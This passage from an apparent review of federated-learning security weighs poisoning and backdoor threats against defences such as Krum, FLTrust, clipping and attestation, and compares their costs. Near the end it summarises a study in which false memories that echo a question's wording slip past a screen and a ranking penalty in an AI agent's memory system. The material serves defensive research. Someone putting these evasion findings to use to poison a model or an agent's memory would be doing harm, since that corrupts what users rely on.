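The argument also relies on a layer besides aggregation, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider already prevents Sybil attacks. They say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before using federated learning. Their conclusion is therefore that simple aggregation is enough when the provider effectively controls who takes part. It also covers only attacks on overall accuracy, not persistent backdoors like those that got past clipping in Lycklama and colleagues' tests.

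Mouri and colleagues replied in 2026 that malware could infect many phones without any need to coordinate them. They tested their attack with 20 per cent of clients hostile, 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by 81 points with plain averaging, 12.5 with Multi-Krum and 7 with FLTrust. An attacker using malware would still have to infect that many devices. Mouri and colleagues cite the Android malware families Triada and Joker as precedents, but don't show that either reached such a share.

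Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that most attack papers exaggerate the danger. Many of these papers let the same attackers take part in every round, whereas a real server chooses clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four selected in 99 per cent of rounds. Chen and colleagues also gave the simulated clients uneven data, different processing speeds and unreliable connections. Attack effects then varied more between datasets and between rounds. Several attacks that had looked strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, even though the server used only plain averaging.

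Yet Chen and colleagues treat 1 to 10 per cent as a practical share of attackers, which is 100 to 1,000 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' figure for model poisoning. At 10 per cent, a server that picks 10 of 100 clients would select at least one attacker in about two-thirds of rounds. None of these estimates comes from a count of compromised clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues based theirs on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists.

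The case for simple defences is strong for attacks on overall accuracy in a federation of millions of phones, but weaker for small federations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a break-in at a member organisation unlikely, but in a network of 38 hospitals, one break-in would compromise 2.6 per cent of the members, more than 250 times the 0.01 per cent estimate. Souly and colleagues' results also suggest that a percentage may be the wrong measure for backdoors.

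### What operators use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing Gboard, Siri, WeBank and IBM. Available software has changed little since. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, including ones from Google, Microsoft, Huawei, ByteDance and Baidu. All 14 support plain averaging and at least one privacy technique, but 11 offer no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source Flower, offer Krum. FedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, which combines Krum's selection with trimming.

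This list describes what the software can do, not which features operators switch on. Six of the platforms only simulate federated learning, and a company may add private defences.

Google documents added protection for Gboard, intended mainly to keep the data private. Daly and colleagues describe how training now runs in trusted execution environments on Google's servers, so phone owners can poison the model only with false examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider ten times as many attackers plausible for data poisoning as for forged updates, but data poisoning usually does less damage.

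Companies that train language models on strangers' computers, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, document more layers of defense. They cannot rely on contracts or assume that attackers control only a small share of the computers, because anyone may join and cheating can be profitable.

### What extra layers cost

Rules that compare every pair of updates require a lot of computation in large rounds. With 5,000 clients, Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons, while norm clipping measures 5,000 lengths. Some rules also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on small photographs with uneven data, plain averaging, norm clipping and trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, while the median reached 84.2 per cent and Krum only 46.9 per cent.

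Adversarial training took up much of ZTA-FL's extra training time but did little against poisoning. Singh and colleagues estimate that using fewer altered examples would cut the system's overhead from 97 to 43 per cent but lower robustness by 2.1 per cent. Attestation added very little time, so it may be worth having even if it stops only impostors.

Extra checks can also weaken privacy, since most robust aggregation rules require access to individual updates and trust scores require participants to have lasting identities. Singh and colleagues warn that their analysis of each model's attention could reveal information about the validation data. Adding noise to protect privacy would reduce that risk but make the analysis less useful.

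Adding layers may also exclude more honest clients. If each of three layers wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, the layers together exclude about 14 per cent of honest clients each round. If all three layers reject the same clients, the total stays at 5 per cent, but those clients may never contribute. Such overlap seems likely in practice because many defences flag clients with unusual data, such as a clinic with rare patients.

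*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests two layers of defence in a memory system for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. One layer screens each new memory for suspicious content, and the other ranks memories from untrusted sources lower. When false statements made up 1.2 per cent of the memories, the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85 to 30 per cent. The screen accepted all 360 false statements because they were ordinary sentences with no hidden instructions. The ranking had no detectable effect at its default setting. A false statement gained 0.32 points of similarity by echoing the wording of the question, while the penalty for an untrusted source could offset a gain of at most 0.175.

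A stronger penalty raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent when trusted sources held the answers. But when the answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, because the ranking excluded every memory that contained an answer. Karunanidhi found no setting that resisted the attack without this effect. He suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but does not test the idea.

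A federated server could likewise reserve a fixed share of the average for clients with low trust scores, which would limit the harm they could do without excluding them. SHeRAA-FL already does something similar in some rounds. The share would have to depend on how many clients receive it, or a lone low-scoring client could get too much weight.
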